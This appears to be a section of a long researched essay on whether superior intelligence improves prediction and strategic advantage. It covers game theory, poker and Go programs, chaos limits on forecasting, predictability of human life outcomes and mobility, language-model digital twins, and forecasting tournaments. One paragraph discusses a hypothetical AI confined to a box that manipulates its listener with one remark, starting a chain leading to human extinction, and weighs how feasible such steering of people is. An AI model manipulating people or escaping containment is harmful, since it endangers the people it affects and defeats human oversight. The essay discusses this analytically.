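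In Brams's analysis, the harm also disappears if Ben has foresight too, or if one player can keep moving after the other has to stop. But in *Superior Beings* (2007), Brams also describes a second paradox that even the freedom to move may not resolve. The philosopher Jeff Jordan argues in *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) that the original paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player just chooses a strategy. He adds that omniscience isn't the only divine property that can be a disadvantage in these games.

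The two positions can be reconciled. Brams shows that Anna would escape if the players could take back their choices, and Jordan is right that this makes it a different game. Neither suggests that she would do better in the original game by predicting more accurately.

Besides foresight, Brams considered giving his superior being other powers, such as more stamina than its opponent or the ability to make threats. He found that none of these other powers was effective in 31 of the 57 games where the players disagree about which outcome is best. He stresses that such results are conceptual and have no empirical support. A count of possible games also doesn't measure how often people face each one.

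### The advantage of having no choice

The economist Thomas Schelling had already explained why weakness of this kind can be useful. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka, 1978) credits him and other theorists of conflict with observing that someone who wants to deter an opponent may benefit from being irrational, having fewer options or lacking information. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagined two parachutists who have landed some distance apart and need to meet, though neither wants to walk. If one of them radios that his receiver is broken and that he will wait on his hill, the other has to walk because the first man can't hear any objections.

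A driver in Chicken can do the same by throwing the steering wheel out of the window, an example made famous by the strategist Herman Kahn. This works only if the other driver sees it happen and still has time to swerve. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash. A reader of the forum post observed that a rock resting on the accelerator would beat any intelligent opponent at Chicken. Another objected that a rock has nothing to lose and so can't be said to win, but a person with slow reactions or bad judgement could have the same advantage.

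Anna therefore needs a way to commit herself more than better foresight. If she can visibly lock her steering before Ben decides, he has to swerve, and it no longer matters that she could have predicted him. Her intelligence may help her see the problem early enough to do this, or to refuse to play. But she also needs a lock that Ben can inspect. A promise is not enough, for the same reason that a rising state in Fearon's theory can't reassure a declining one just by promising restraint.

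Being easy to read can make a promise believable, which may help both sides. Brams applied this idea to the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which he treated as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each side scores arming while the other disarms as 4, both disarming as 3, both arming as 2 and disarming alone as 1. Suppose also that each side disarms only if it predicts that the other will. If predictions are right with probability *p*, a side that disarms gets 3*p* + (1 − *p*) on average, and a side that arms gets 2*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Disarming is better when *p* is above 75%.

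Brams thought it reasonable to assume that both superpowers had such predictive ability, because they had satellites and other means of detection. However, a side that predicts its rival will disarm would still gain by arming, so it will follow the rule only if it expects the rival to detect a change of plan in time. Satellite images can be used to count missiles, but they may not show what a government intends, as with the Iraqi troops near Kuwait in 1990.

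### Two-thirds of the average

In another game, everyone in a group picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. The average can't exceed 100, so two-thirds of it can't exceed about 67, and no one should pick a number above that. If nobody does, two-thirds of the average can't exceed about 44. Repeating this argument lowers the limit to about 30, then 20, and eventually zero, so the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose zero.

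Anyone who follows the argument all the way to zero will probably lose against ordinary people. When the economist Rosemarie Nagel ran the game with students in Germany, in experiments published in 1995, the average in the first round was about 37, so the best answer was about 24. Many of the students seemed to reason only one or two steps. The first step is to expect random choices, averaging 50, and pick 33. The second is to expect everybody else to pick 33 and so pick 22, which would have come close to winning.

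The best number of steps depends on the other players. In 1997 the *Financial Times* ran the game as a contest for its readers, and their average was about 19, which made 13 the winning number. A choice of 22, which would have done well in Nagel's classroom, would have lost. A very good reasoner can work out every step of the argument from the rules, but she needs information about the other players to know where to stop. The best stopping point also changes as people learn. Nagel's students played four rounds and moved towards zero as they saw the earlier results.

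In the two-player version of the game, players don't need to guess how far their opponent will reason. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always closer to the lower one, so zero can't lose. Yet when Brit Grosskopf and Nagel tested this version in 2008, only about a tenth of students and fewer than two-fifths of academics at conferences chose zero. The others could have gained from better reasoning alone.

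Harmen de Weerd, Rineke Verbrugge and Bart Verheij measured the value of extra steps of reasoning about an opponent in *How Much Does It Help to Know What She Knows You Know?* (2013). They simulated agents playing four competitive games, including rock-paper-scissors. The simplest agents looked only for patterns in the opponent's behaviour. A first-order agent could also consider what the opponent would expect it to do. A second-order agent could also consider that the opponent might be reasoning about it in the same way, and so on. The agents relied more on whichever kind of reasoning had predicted best.

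In simulations of four games, first-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents who could reason less deeply, but a third order added little further advantage. One reason, in rock-paper-scissors, is that the recommended moves soon repeat. If I expect rock, I should play paper. If my opponent expects paper, he will play scissors, so I should play rock. If he expects that, he will play paper, so I should play scissors, and one more step brings me back to paper. The simulations don't show that deep reasoning is always useless, since all four games were fairly simple and the opponents reasoned in the same general way as the agents they faced.

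Researchers have since given the guessing game to language models. In *Strategizing with AI* (2025), Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues repeated classic experiments with several models. Most of the models chose lower numbers than people had, and they adjusted their choices to how sophisticated their opponents were supposed to be. But they failed to use the strategy that can't lose in the two-player game. In another 2025 study, Kyung-Hoon Kim tested 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and told them they were playing against people in some trials and against AI systems in others. Twenty-one of the models clearly distinguished between the two and treated AI systems as more rational.

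Kim interpreted this as a form of self-awareness, though a model could do the same by applying what it learned in training about people and AI. The game and its results appear in many textbooks, so a model's good answer may come from memorized accounts of how people usually play. That would still help it win, but it wouldn't show that the model could work out where to stop in an unfamiliar game. Newer models have also overtaken the ones these two studies tested.

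### Winning without reading anyone

In some games a player can do well while ignoring how the opponent thinks. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average result that each side can guarantee whatever the other does. An equilibrium strategy guarantees this result even if the opponent knows the strategy, provided he can't see how its random choices will turn out.

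A simplified poker hand shows how this works. There is $100 in the pot. The bettor is equally likely to hold the best hand or a worthless one, and her opponent can't tell which. She can bet $100 or give up the pot. If she bets, he can fold or pay $100 to see her cards.

Suppose she always bets with the best hand and bluffs half the time with the worthless one. If her opponent always folds, she wins $100 with the good hand and an average of $50 with the bad one. If he always calls, she wins $200 with the good hand and loses an average of $50 with the bad one. Her overall average is $75 in both cases, and also if he mixes folding and calling, so she doesn't need to know how often he calls.

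If she did know, she could win more. Against someone who always calls, she should never bluff, which raises her average by $25 to $100 a hand. But if he notices and starts to fold every time, her average drops to $50, which is $25 below where it started.

In this hand, an opponent who calls or folds badly loses nothing extra against the equilibrium strategy. In full poker, many mistakes, such as folding an unbeatable hand, lose money even against a player who isn't looking for them. An equilibrium player can therefore win steadily by letting others make mistakes.

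The best poker programs of the 2010s relied on this. They learned by playing against themselves or by solving huge numbers of positions. After each hand, a typical program calculated how much better each alternative action would have done, then used the better ones more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of its strategies approaches an equilibrium.

In 2015, Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced Cepheus, a program for two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent who knew its entire strategy would win, on average, less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand).

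The version without fixed bet sizes is far too large to solve in this way, but two programs beat professionals at it soon afterwards. DeepStack won about 49 big blinds per 100 hands against 33 professionals, over nearly 45,000 hands. Libratus won about 15 per 100 against four leading specialists, over 120,000 hands in January 2017. The figures don't show that DeepStack was stronger, because Libratus faced much tougher opponents. Each night, Libratus worked out better replies to bet sizes that the professionals had been using against it. It was filling gaps in its own strategy and did not need to build a picture of how each of them thought.

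In these games, more calculation replaced knowledge of the opponent. The rules specify every possible hand and every payoff, so a program can find a nearly unbeatable strategy before playing anyone. The minister who depends on a biased engineer has no such rules, and her dealings with him aren't zero-sum.

### More than two players

The guarantee fails when a third player joins. Suppose three people each show a coin, and if one coin differs from the other two, its owner pays each of the others a dollar. If they all toss fair coins, everyone breaks even on average. But if two of them secretly agree to show the same side each time, only the third can be the odd one out. He then pays $2 in half the rounds, and he can't prevent this unless he learns which side they have chosen.

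With several players, this kind of failure can happen without any conspiracy. A game may have many equilibria, and if each player chooses a strategy from a different one, the combination may not be an equilibrium. Despite this, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, who had built Libratus, reported in 2019 that their program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. Over 10,000 hands, it won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands (with a standard error of 2.5), a high rate against such strong players. Poker may suit this approach unusually well because the rules forbid players to cooperate and most hands soon come down to two people.

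In Diplomacy, by contrast, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances, playing well depends partly on predicting people. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent for a version without conversation, using only games against itself. It learned a way of playing that worked poorly with agents trained on human games. Cicero, a program Meta announced in 2022, combined planning with a model of how people play and talk. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the average of the people it played.

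Programs continue to beat the best people at two-player games with hidden information. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues described a program for Stratego, a game in which players can't see the ranks of the enemy's pieces. They judged the program vastly better than the best human players, and it cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

A program that beats the best human players can still lose to much weaker opponents. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by setting up a circular pattern of stones that KataGo misjudged, although ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program. In 2023 a strong amateur learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against a leading Go program without a computer's help during play. Go has a perfect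 strategy that would be safe from such attacks, but KataGo only approximates it, and its errors were in positions it rarely met.

### Exploiting habits

Against people, a program can often win more than the value of the game by looking for habits. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies and searched for patterns in its opponent's choices. It won about 53% of nearly 10,000 rounds against his colleagues, too many to be explained by luck. Claude Shannon, also at Bell Labs, built a simpler machine that recorded whether the player switched sides after particular sequences of wins and losses. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation arose, the machine bet that they would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

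An equilibrium strategy would have won only half of these rounds, however predictable the opponent was. But the machines gave up the protection it gives against being exploited. Anyone who tracked what Shannon's machine had recorded could work out its next guess whenever it wasn't choosing at random, and do the opposite.

A player can sometimes exploit habits without taking this risk. Sam Ganzfried and Sandholm showed that in some repeated zero-sum games, a player can start with an equilibrium strategy and wait for the opponent to make mistakes that lower his expected payoff even against that strategy. She can then risk those gains on a guess about his habits and, even if the guess is wrong, do no worse on average than the value of the game. This can't work in matching pennies, because every choice does equally well against a player who chooses by flipping a fair coin, so a player can't try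 to profit from a habit without risking a loss.

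## How predictable people are

David Hagelbarger's machine won only slightly more than half of its rounds of matching pennies. A better machine might have won more, but not against someone who chose by tossing a coin. A poor record of prediction can therefore mean that forecasters could do better, which more intelligence can help with, or that they are already close to a limit that more intelligence can't raise.

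The highest accuracy a forecaster can reach also depends on what they know. For a fair coin toss, it is 50% for someone who must guess before the coin lands and 100% for someone who can see how it landed.

### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If a forecaster's error doubles every period, a starting error of *e* becomes 2ⁿ*e* after *n* periods. The forecast stops being useful once the error reaches a limit *L*, which takes log₂(*L*/*e*) periods. Because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately adds only about 10 periods of useful forecast, and measuring it a million times more accurately adds about 20.

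A conference paper, *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), illustrates this with a simple rule: square a number and subtract 1.9. Starting from 0.5, the rule gives −1.65, then 0.8225, and the numbers stay between −2 and 2 without settling into a pattern. Suppose the number is an object's position in metres, and a forecaster measures its starting position to within a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the size of an atom. Her forecasts are good for 49 steps, or 74 if she measures a million times more precisely. Even at the Planck length, which the paper takes as the limit of any possible measurement, she would get only about 154. Greater intelligence would not help her, because she already knows the rule exactly and can calculate as fast as she likes. More precise measurements would help, but even a large gain in precision adds relatively few steps.

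The weather is the best-known real example. Heninger and Johnson (2023) note in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that after about ten days, atmospheric simulations are less accurate than a guess based on the historical average for the place and season. Other researchers put the limit for local forecasts at 15 or 16 days, however good the data.

Even a well-established limit on prediction may be wrong. In 2025, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim adjusted the starting conditions for GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, until its forecasts fitted the weather that followed. The forecasts then stayed useful for more than 30 days. This method can't be used in real time because it requires knowing the later weather, and some of the adjustments probably made up for faults in the model. But the result suggests that the supposed two-week limit on weather forecasts may be partly due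 to inadequate measurement.

### Is a brain like the weather?

Heninger and Johnson, writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, ask whether chaos would limit even a superintelligence. They point out that nerve cells can behave chaotically. If every level of the brain amplifies uncertainty from the level below, then unavoidable uncertainty about single atoms will eventually affect what a person does. No intelligence could then reliably forecast everything about that person, which would make them harder to manipulate.

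The evidence for chaos is strongest in small parts of the nervous system. According to AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), errors in predicting one network of guinea pig neurons double every 5 to 10 milliseconds. The retina responds the same way to every flash of a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second. At faster rates, its response repeats only every second flash, then every fourth, and above 15 flashes a second it becomes chaotic. Recordings of the whole brain during an epileptic seizure also show chaos, with errors doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, but researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or some kind of noise.

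AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows would stop matching the original within a second, at least where the brain is chaotic. This estimate seems too short, because it treats the time errors take to grow by a fixed factor as the whole forecast horizon. If errors double every 0.4 seconds, a copy accurate to one part in a million would take about eight seconds to go completely wrong. Making the copy another million times more accurate would add only eight more seconds, so this method could not forecast a conversation a week ahead.

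It is much less clear how far this uncertainty affects behaviour that anyone needs to predict. A woman's exact choice of words may depend on a few neurons, but others can still predict that she will go to work on Monday. Similarly, a forecaster can't say whether it will rain on 14 July next year but can safely say that July will be warmer than January. AI Impacts accepts that much of what people do is predictable. People can predict one another fairly well by imagining themselves in the other's place, since their brains work alike. Some processes in the brain also aren't chaotic, and some chaotic ones have stable averages. But those averages may shift unpredictably, as they might when someone loses her faith or falls in love.

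If small uncertainties in a brain do spread to larger scales, the argument supports a limit on how detailed forecasts of that brain can be. We can't use it to determine which everyday behaviour is beyond that limit.

### Steering instead of forecasting

Critics of Heninger and Johnson reply that a capable agent doesn't have to forecast a chaotic system, because it can avoid the chaos or correct its course as it goes. A pinball player can't plan several bounces ahead but, as AI Impacts itself notes, can do better by reacting faster or keeping the ball out of the most chaotic parts of the board.

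Repeatedly squaring a number and subtracting 1.9 shows how much correction can achieve. One number near −0.9663 stays unchanged, but if the starting number is slightly off, the gap nearly doubles with each step, so an error of a thousandth ruins the forecast after about ten steps. Someone who can measure the number to within a thousandth at every step, and then nudge it by up to six thousandths to cancel the error she sees, can keep it within about two thousandths of −0.9663 forever.

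Someone steering a system measures it again at every step and can act on the result, though her measurements are no more precise than a forecaster's. Steering therefore takes access and speed as well as intelligence. According to AI Impacts, whoever controls a chaotic system must be able to push on it in the same way as the disturbances do, before the errors grow too large. For complete control of a brain, this would mean intervening more than once a second, partly at a microscopic scale inside the head. An employer who wants her staff at their desks by nine doesn't need that kind of control. She can set a rule, see who comes in late and talk to them.

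Whether chaos defeats a plan depends on whether the planner can keep correcting it. AI Impacts describes a story in which an AI confined to a box makes one remark to its listener. The remark slightly changes his tone of voice with the next person he meets, which starts a chain of events that ends in human extinction. Chaos makes such a plan hopeless because the AI can't correct anything after the remark. A plan that allows for regular checks is much less vulnerable. But unlike numbers in a mathematical model, people can notice that someone is steering them and push back, leave or make choices by tossing a coin.

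*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be only slightly better than people at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow, because a small advantage can decide a contest. The paper estimates that a chess player who finds a better move than her opponent only 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70% of her games.

### Hit songs in parallel worlds

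Small differences can also grow because people copy one another. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006) describes Music Lab, a website that let Salganik, Dodds and the sociologist Duncan Watts watch this happen several times. The site offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 visitors, most of whom came from a website for teenagers. Visitors could listen to the songs, rate them and download any they liked.

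Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how many earlier visitors had downloaded each song. The site randomly assigned each of them to one of eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero, so the researchers could compare eight histories of the same market.

In every world, popular songs were more popular, and unpopular ones less so, than among people who chose alone. A song's share of downloads also varied more between worlds than between groups of people who chose alone. Both effects grew when the researchers listed songs by popularity instead of scattering them over the page. The best songs, as judged by people who chose alone, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Duncan Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which ranked 26th in quality but came first in one world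 and 40th in another.

According to Salganik and colleagues, knowing more about the songs or the listeners could not remove this unpredictability. A simple model shows why. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and every visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of the downloads so far. Each song's final share is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Before the first visitor arrives, even a forecaster who knows the songs and the rule perfectly can't narrow this range. But if she waits for 100 visitors and finds the two songs level, she can be about 95% sure that each will end up with between 40% and 60% of the downloads. A shop that can watch early sales before it orders more copies can therefore predict much better than a record company that has to choose a band in advance.

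Making a song a hit can be easier than predicting which song will become one. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the very best songs eventually recovered. The researchers could do this because they controlled the ranking participants saw, and someone without access to the site could not have done the same, even with better taste in music.

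### Six years in a family's life

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest called the Fragile Families Challenge. The contest used data from an American survey, now called the Future of Families and Child Wellbeing Study, which has followed thousands of children born in large cities around the year 2000. Contestants received 12,942 facts about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and the age of nine. For half the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had suffered hardship or eviction. They had to predict the same six outcomes for the other families.

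The organisers scored the 160 teams by R², which is 0 for guessing the average for every family and 1 for perfect prediction. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even with an R² of 0.2, the typical error is only about 11% smaller than the error from guessing the average. A simple model using four facts did almost as well as the winners and better than many of the teams. The facts were the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

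The teams used many different methods, but their predictions were much closer to one another than to the truth. This suggests that a cleverer method would not have helped much with these data. The teams did worst on unusual cases, such as children with very high or low grades and families that were evicted. If 6% of families are evicted, a forecaster who predicts no evictions is right about 94% of families but misses every eviction.

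To find out why, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had been far from the best prediction. The paper was published in a journal as *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). It divides squared error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose two children have identical records, but one later averages 2 in school grades and the other 4. The best guess for both is 3, which leaves an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible because no method can tell the two children apart. If the algorithm guesses 3.5 instead, its average squared error rises to 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error.

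The interviews turned up several sources of irreducible error:

- Charles had a predicted average of 3.15 but got 1.75. That term he was attending an online school from the basement, where he often played video games. His mother found out, brought him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.
- Lola did much better than predicted, with 3.75 instead of 3.04. An elderly neighbour, her grandparents and an aunt had all helped her and her mother, but the survey had not measured this kind of support.
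- Hennessey had told the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. It did not reveal that her mother sometimes kicked her out of the house, and she got 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71.

More data would help less than one might expect. Data on more families reduce learning error but can't distinguish children whose records are the same. Asking each family more questions can distinguish them, but it also gives the algorithm more to learn. With 1,000 facts about each child, a model that includes every fact and every pair of facts has 500,500 numbers to estimate, and the contestants had only 2,121 families to learn from.

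"Irreducible" is slightly misleading, since the error is fixed only for a given set of questions and a given gap in time. Anybody who visited Charles during that term could have predicted his bad grades. The contest showed that forecasts made six years ahead from that survey can have only limited accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues expect forecasts over a very short time, such as a day, to be more accurate.

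### Hundreds of outcomes

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (October 2026), Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues also found poor predictions across 484 outcomes from the same survey, which suggests that the original six were not unusually hard to predict. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes their chosen method did no better than guessing the average. Its median improvement in R² over a model that used only one fact was 0.01.

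A few outcomes were much easier to predict. R² was 0.63 for whether a parent would be married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. A model that used only the child's sex and height at age nine, relative to other nine-year-olds, predicted later height just as well as the elaborate method.

Combined measures were somewhat easier to predict than single answers. The median R² was 0.06 for scales such as "material hardship", which averages 11 questions about hunger, unpaid bills and similar troubles, and 0.02 for everything else. Averaging many questions cancels out some of the chance events that decide whether a family misses one particular bill.

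These figures come from half of the families, because the researchers are keeping the other half for a final check. They used standard methods rather than newer ones, such as models trained in advance on many kinds of tables. Some of the error may therefore be avoidable, but the similar results from the contest and from thousands of automatically built models suggest that better algorithms alone would not remove most of it.

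Better questions might improve predictions further. Cantrell and colleagues cite a comparison in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a huge government register. The survey had asked people whether they intended to have children. Asking is an easy way to learn people's plans, but it works only when they have no reason to lie.

### Where people go

Over short periods, routine makes people much more predictable. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility* (2010), Chaoming Song, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people, which showed the nearest phone mast whenever someone used their phone. Given the pattern of a person's earlier movements, the remaining uncertainty about their location in the next hour averaged 0.8 bits, which is less than if they were equally likely to be in either of two places.

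From this they calculated that the best possible forecaster would name the right place in at most 93% of hours. Suppose a person has 64 regular places, and a forecaster is right 93% of the time. The remaining uncertainty is about 0.37 bits over whether the forecaster is right, plus about 0.42 bits over which of the other 63 places it is when he is wrong, or about 0.8 bits in total. Hardly anyone in the study had a ceiling below 80%, even among those who travelled widely. A forecaster who named the place where each person was most often found at that hour of the week would have been right about 70% of the time.

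The 93% figure is high largely because people stay in one place for hours at a time. In 2017, Edin Lind Ikanovic and Anders Mollgaard tracked 604 people by GPS and studied the harder problem of predicting where someone would go next when they moved. The ceiling on accuracy fell to about 71%. A forecaster who is right 93% of the time by predicting that people will stay put may still be useless to someone who needs to know when they will leave.

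People's response to a rare event can be predictable even when the event isn't. Xin Lu, Linus Bengtsson and Petter Holme studied the phone records of 1.9 million people in Haiti before and after the earthquake of January 2010. Nobody could have predicted the day of the earthquake, and hundreds of thousands of people left the capital in the weeks that followed. Yet their movements were about as predictable as before, and many of them went to places where they already had close social ties, such as where they had spent Christmas. A planner who knew people's habits could have worked out fairly well where to send food.

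### Predicting the next choice

Language models have made it easier to predict choices in psychological experiments. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues announced Centaur, a version of Meta's open model Llama that they trained further on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The tasks included gambling, memory tests and simple games. Given a description of the task and what the participant has done so far, Centaur assigns a probability to each possible next choice.

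Its developers tested it on participants whose data it had not seen. On average (a geometric mean), it assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with about 57% for models that psychologists had designed for those particular experiments. It beat the specialised models in all but one comparison. It also did well on some tasks whose story or structure had been changed from those in its training data.

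Critics doubt that Centaur works the way a human mind does. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could repeat a list of 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always pick a certain letter. A person who understood the order would have obeyed it, but Centaur often kept predicting the choices participants had made under the original instructions. It may therefore have relied on patterns in the data without using the meaning of the task.

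A forecaster can use a pattern without explaining it, as Shannon's machine did in matching pennies. But the criticism also matters for prediction, because a program that ignores the instructions will make wrong predictions when they change. Centaur has narrowed the gap for small choices in laboratory tasks, where it is given the options and the participant's recent behaviour. A forecaster has far less information when someone is choosing a career or deciding whether to leave a marriage.

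### Copies of particular people

Other researchers have built "digital twins", language models meant to answer as particular people would. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer question 1,052 Americans for two hours each. They then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a social survey as that person. Its answers matched the person's own about 69% of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers only about 81% of the time, so the model was 85% as accurate as the people themselves at reproducing their answers. Models given only basic facts such as age, sex and race were about 71% as accurate.

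People's own inconsistency roughly limits how accurately they can be predicted, and by this measure predictions come fairly close to that limit. But many survey questions are easy to guess because most people give similar answers. In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues ran a harder test. They built digital twins of Americans who had already answered about 500 questions, then compared the twins with the real people in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's averaged only about 0.2, which means the twins accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. The twins' answers also varied less than the people's did. Giving the twins more detail about each person improved their predictions of who would score higher or lower than others, but hardly improved their predictions of exact answers.

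Language models have done much better at predicting the average results of some experiments. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, in which different groups read different messages or questions. They asked GPT-4 how various kinds of people would respond and averaged its answers. Its predictions of 476 effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. For studies that were still unpublished, and so could not have been in its training data, the correlation was 0.90. But GPT-4 exaggerated the size of the effects, and it did worse on large studies that compared many similar treatments.

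Averages are easier to predict than individual behavior, partly because independent deviations cancel out. Errors that the model makes about everyone don't cancel, and in the study by Peng and colleagues, adding more detail about individuals didn't noticeably improve predictions of the group average. A campaign manager could use such a model to choose between two leaflets, but not to predict how a particular person will vote.

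### Forecasting tournaments

In forecasting tournaments, people give probabilities for events such as elections, wars and price changes. Organisers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared error of the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Everyone can read the same news, but the best human forecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls superforecasters, have beaten other participants year after year, so skill makes a difference.

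AI systems have been catching up with superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that have not yet happened, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In October 2025, the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. Lower scores are better, and GPT-4, from 2023, had scored about 0.131. If the trend continued, models would match superforecasters in late 2026, though the institute's margin of error ran from December 2025 to January 2028. The best models have improved a great deal since that report.

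Systems that combine several models with news searches have also done well against people in open contests. One from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer 2025 cup on the forecasting site Metaculus, and reportedly fourth in the next one. Part of its advantage is that it can update every forecast whenever there is news, which most people don't have time to do.

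Better models have narrowed the gap in tournaments, but thousands of models made little difference to the family survey. The two tasks differ mainly in the information available. Tournament forecasters can usually read the latest news, and often much else, about an event weeks or months away. There is no such coverage of private details like whether Charles is doing his schoolwork in the basement.

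Even if AI systems overtake the superforecasters, we won't know how much more they could improve. Suppose each event in a set has a 10% chance of happening, given everything that anyone could find out. A forecaster who says 10% every time will score 0.09 on average, and no forecaster can expect to do better. A score of 0.08 could therefore be close to the best possible for one set of questions and far from it for another. One way to find out is to keep trying better forecasters and better sources of information on the same questions and see which still lower the score.

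## Whether more intelligent agents get more from others

Predicting people is often a step towards getting something from them, such as their cooperation, money or consent. If intelligence helps with this, people who do well on reasoning tests should do well in games and jobs where the result depends on others, and more capable AI systems should be more persuasive. Researchers have found some evidence for both, though much of the advantage comes from something other than reading people better.

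### Cooperation among high scorers

In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos gave students at the University of Warwick a Raven test, which asks people to complete abstract patterns. They put the higher and lower scorers into separate groups that were otherwise very similar, and had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma within each group. If both players cooperated in a round, each earned 48 points, and if both defected, each earned 25. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the cooperator earned 12. After each round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

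A player who defects against a cooperator gains only 2 points. If the partner then defects too, the player earns 23 points less in every later round. With a 75% chance of continuing after each round, there are three more rounds on average, so the expected loss is about 69 points.

Groups of higher and lower scorers began with similar rates of cooperation. The higher scorers gradually came close to full cooperation, while the lower scorers cooperated less over time. The gap came from small but persistent differences in how players responded when a partner had cooperated. It disappeared when the experimenters made each match likely to end sooner. The personality traits of agreeableness and conscientiousness had only temporary effects.

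Here intelligence helped people to cooperate. Patience in the ordinary sense can't explain much of this, because players had their money by the end of the session. The more intelligent players seem to have been better at seeing what a defection would cost them later and at sticking to a plan. Each gained only because the partner cooperated too, so they didn't earn more by outwitting anyone.

An able player therefore depends on having the right partners. In a 2022 paper, the same three economists mixed higher and lower scorers. The lower scorers earned more than they had among themselves, and the higher scorers earned somewhat less. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found that telling players one another's scores reduced cooperation, because abler players trusted less able partners less. In another game, where both players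 want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome, the abler players tried to force the one they preferred. This made coordination fail more often when the two outcomes were not very unequal.

### Dividing a fixed prize

The guessing game has a fixed prize, so one player can earn more only if another earns less, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma everyone can gain at once. In *Cognitive Ability, Character Skills, and Learning to Play Equilibrium*, Gill and Prowse (2016) had 780 students at the University of Arizona take a Raven test and then play the guessing game ten times in groups of three. In each round, the student whose guess was closest to 70% of the group's average guess won $6. The students knew whether they and the other two had scored in the top or bottom half of their session on the Raven test.

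More able students chose lower numbers and earned more. In the last two rounds, all three members of a high-scoring group chose zero, the equilibrium number, 29% of the time, compared with 15% for mixed groups and 13% for low-scoring groups. But a group of three high scorers received the same total as a group of three low scorers, $60 over the ten rounds, so students earned more from their ability only when they played against someone less able.

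Part of the advantage came from prediction. Gill and Prowse fitted a model of how many steps ahead each student reasoned, and found that abler students reasoned further when their opponents were abler too, while less able students didn't adjust in this way. According to the model, low scorers in mixed groups earned $7.75 less than they would have with the best depth of reasoning for their situation, and high scorers earned $4.61 less. The average student won $20, so even the high scorers missed out on a substantial amount.

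Among the 270 students who filled in personality questionnaires, the more agreeable and emotionally stable ones also chose numbers closer to equilibrium and earned more, though reasoning ability affected choices about 75% more strongly. Agreeable people may be better at imagining what others think, as some psychologists have suggested, and calm people may reason better under pressure.

### Truck drivers and managers

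Students playing for a few dollars may not be typical. Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009), in *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, tested about 1,000 trainee truck drivers at an American company. In one game, two trainees started with $5 each. The first could keep his $5 or send it to the second, who could then send back some of his own $5, and the experimenters doubled both amounts. If both sent their full $5, each ended with $10. If only the first did, he ended with nothing and the second with $15.

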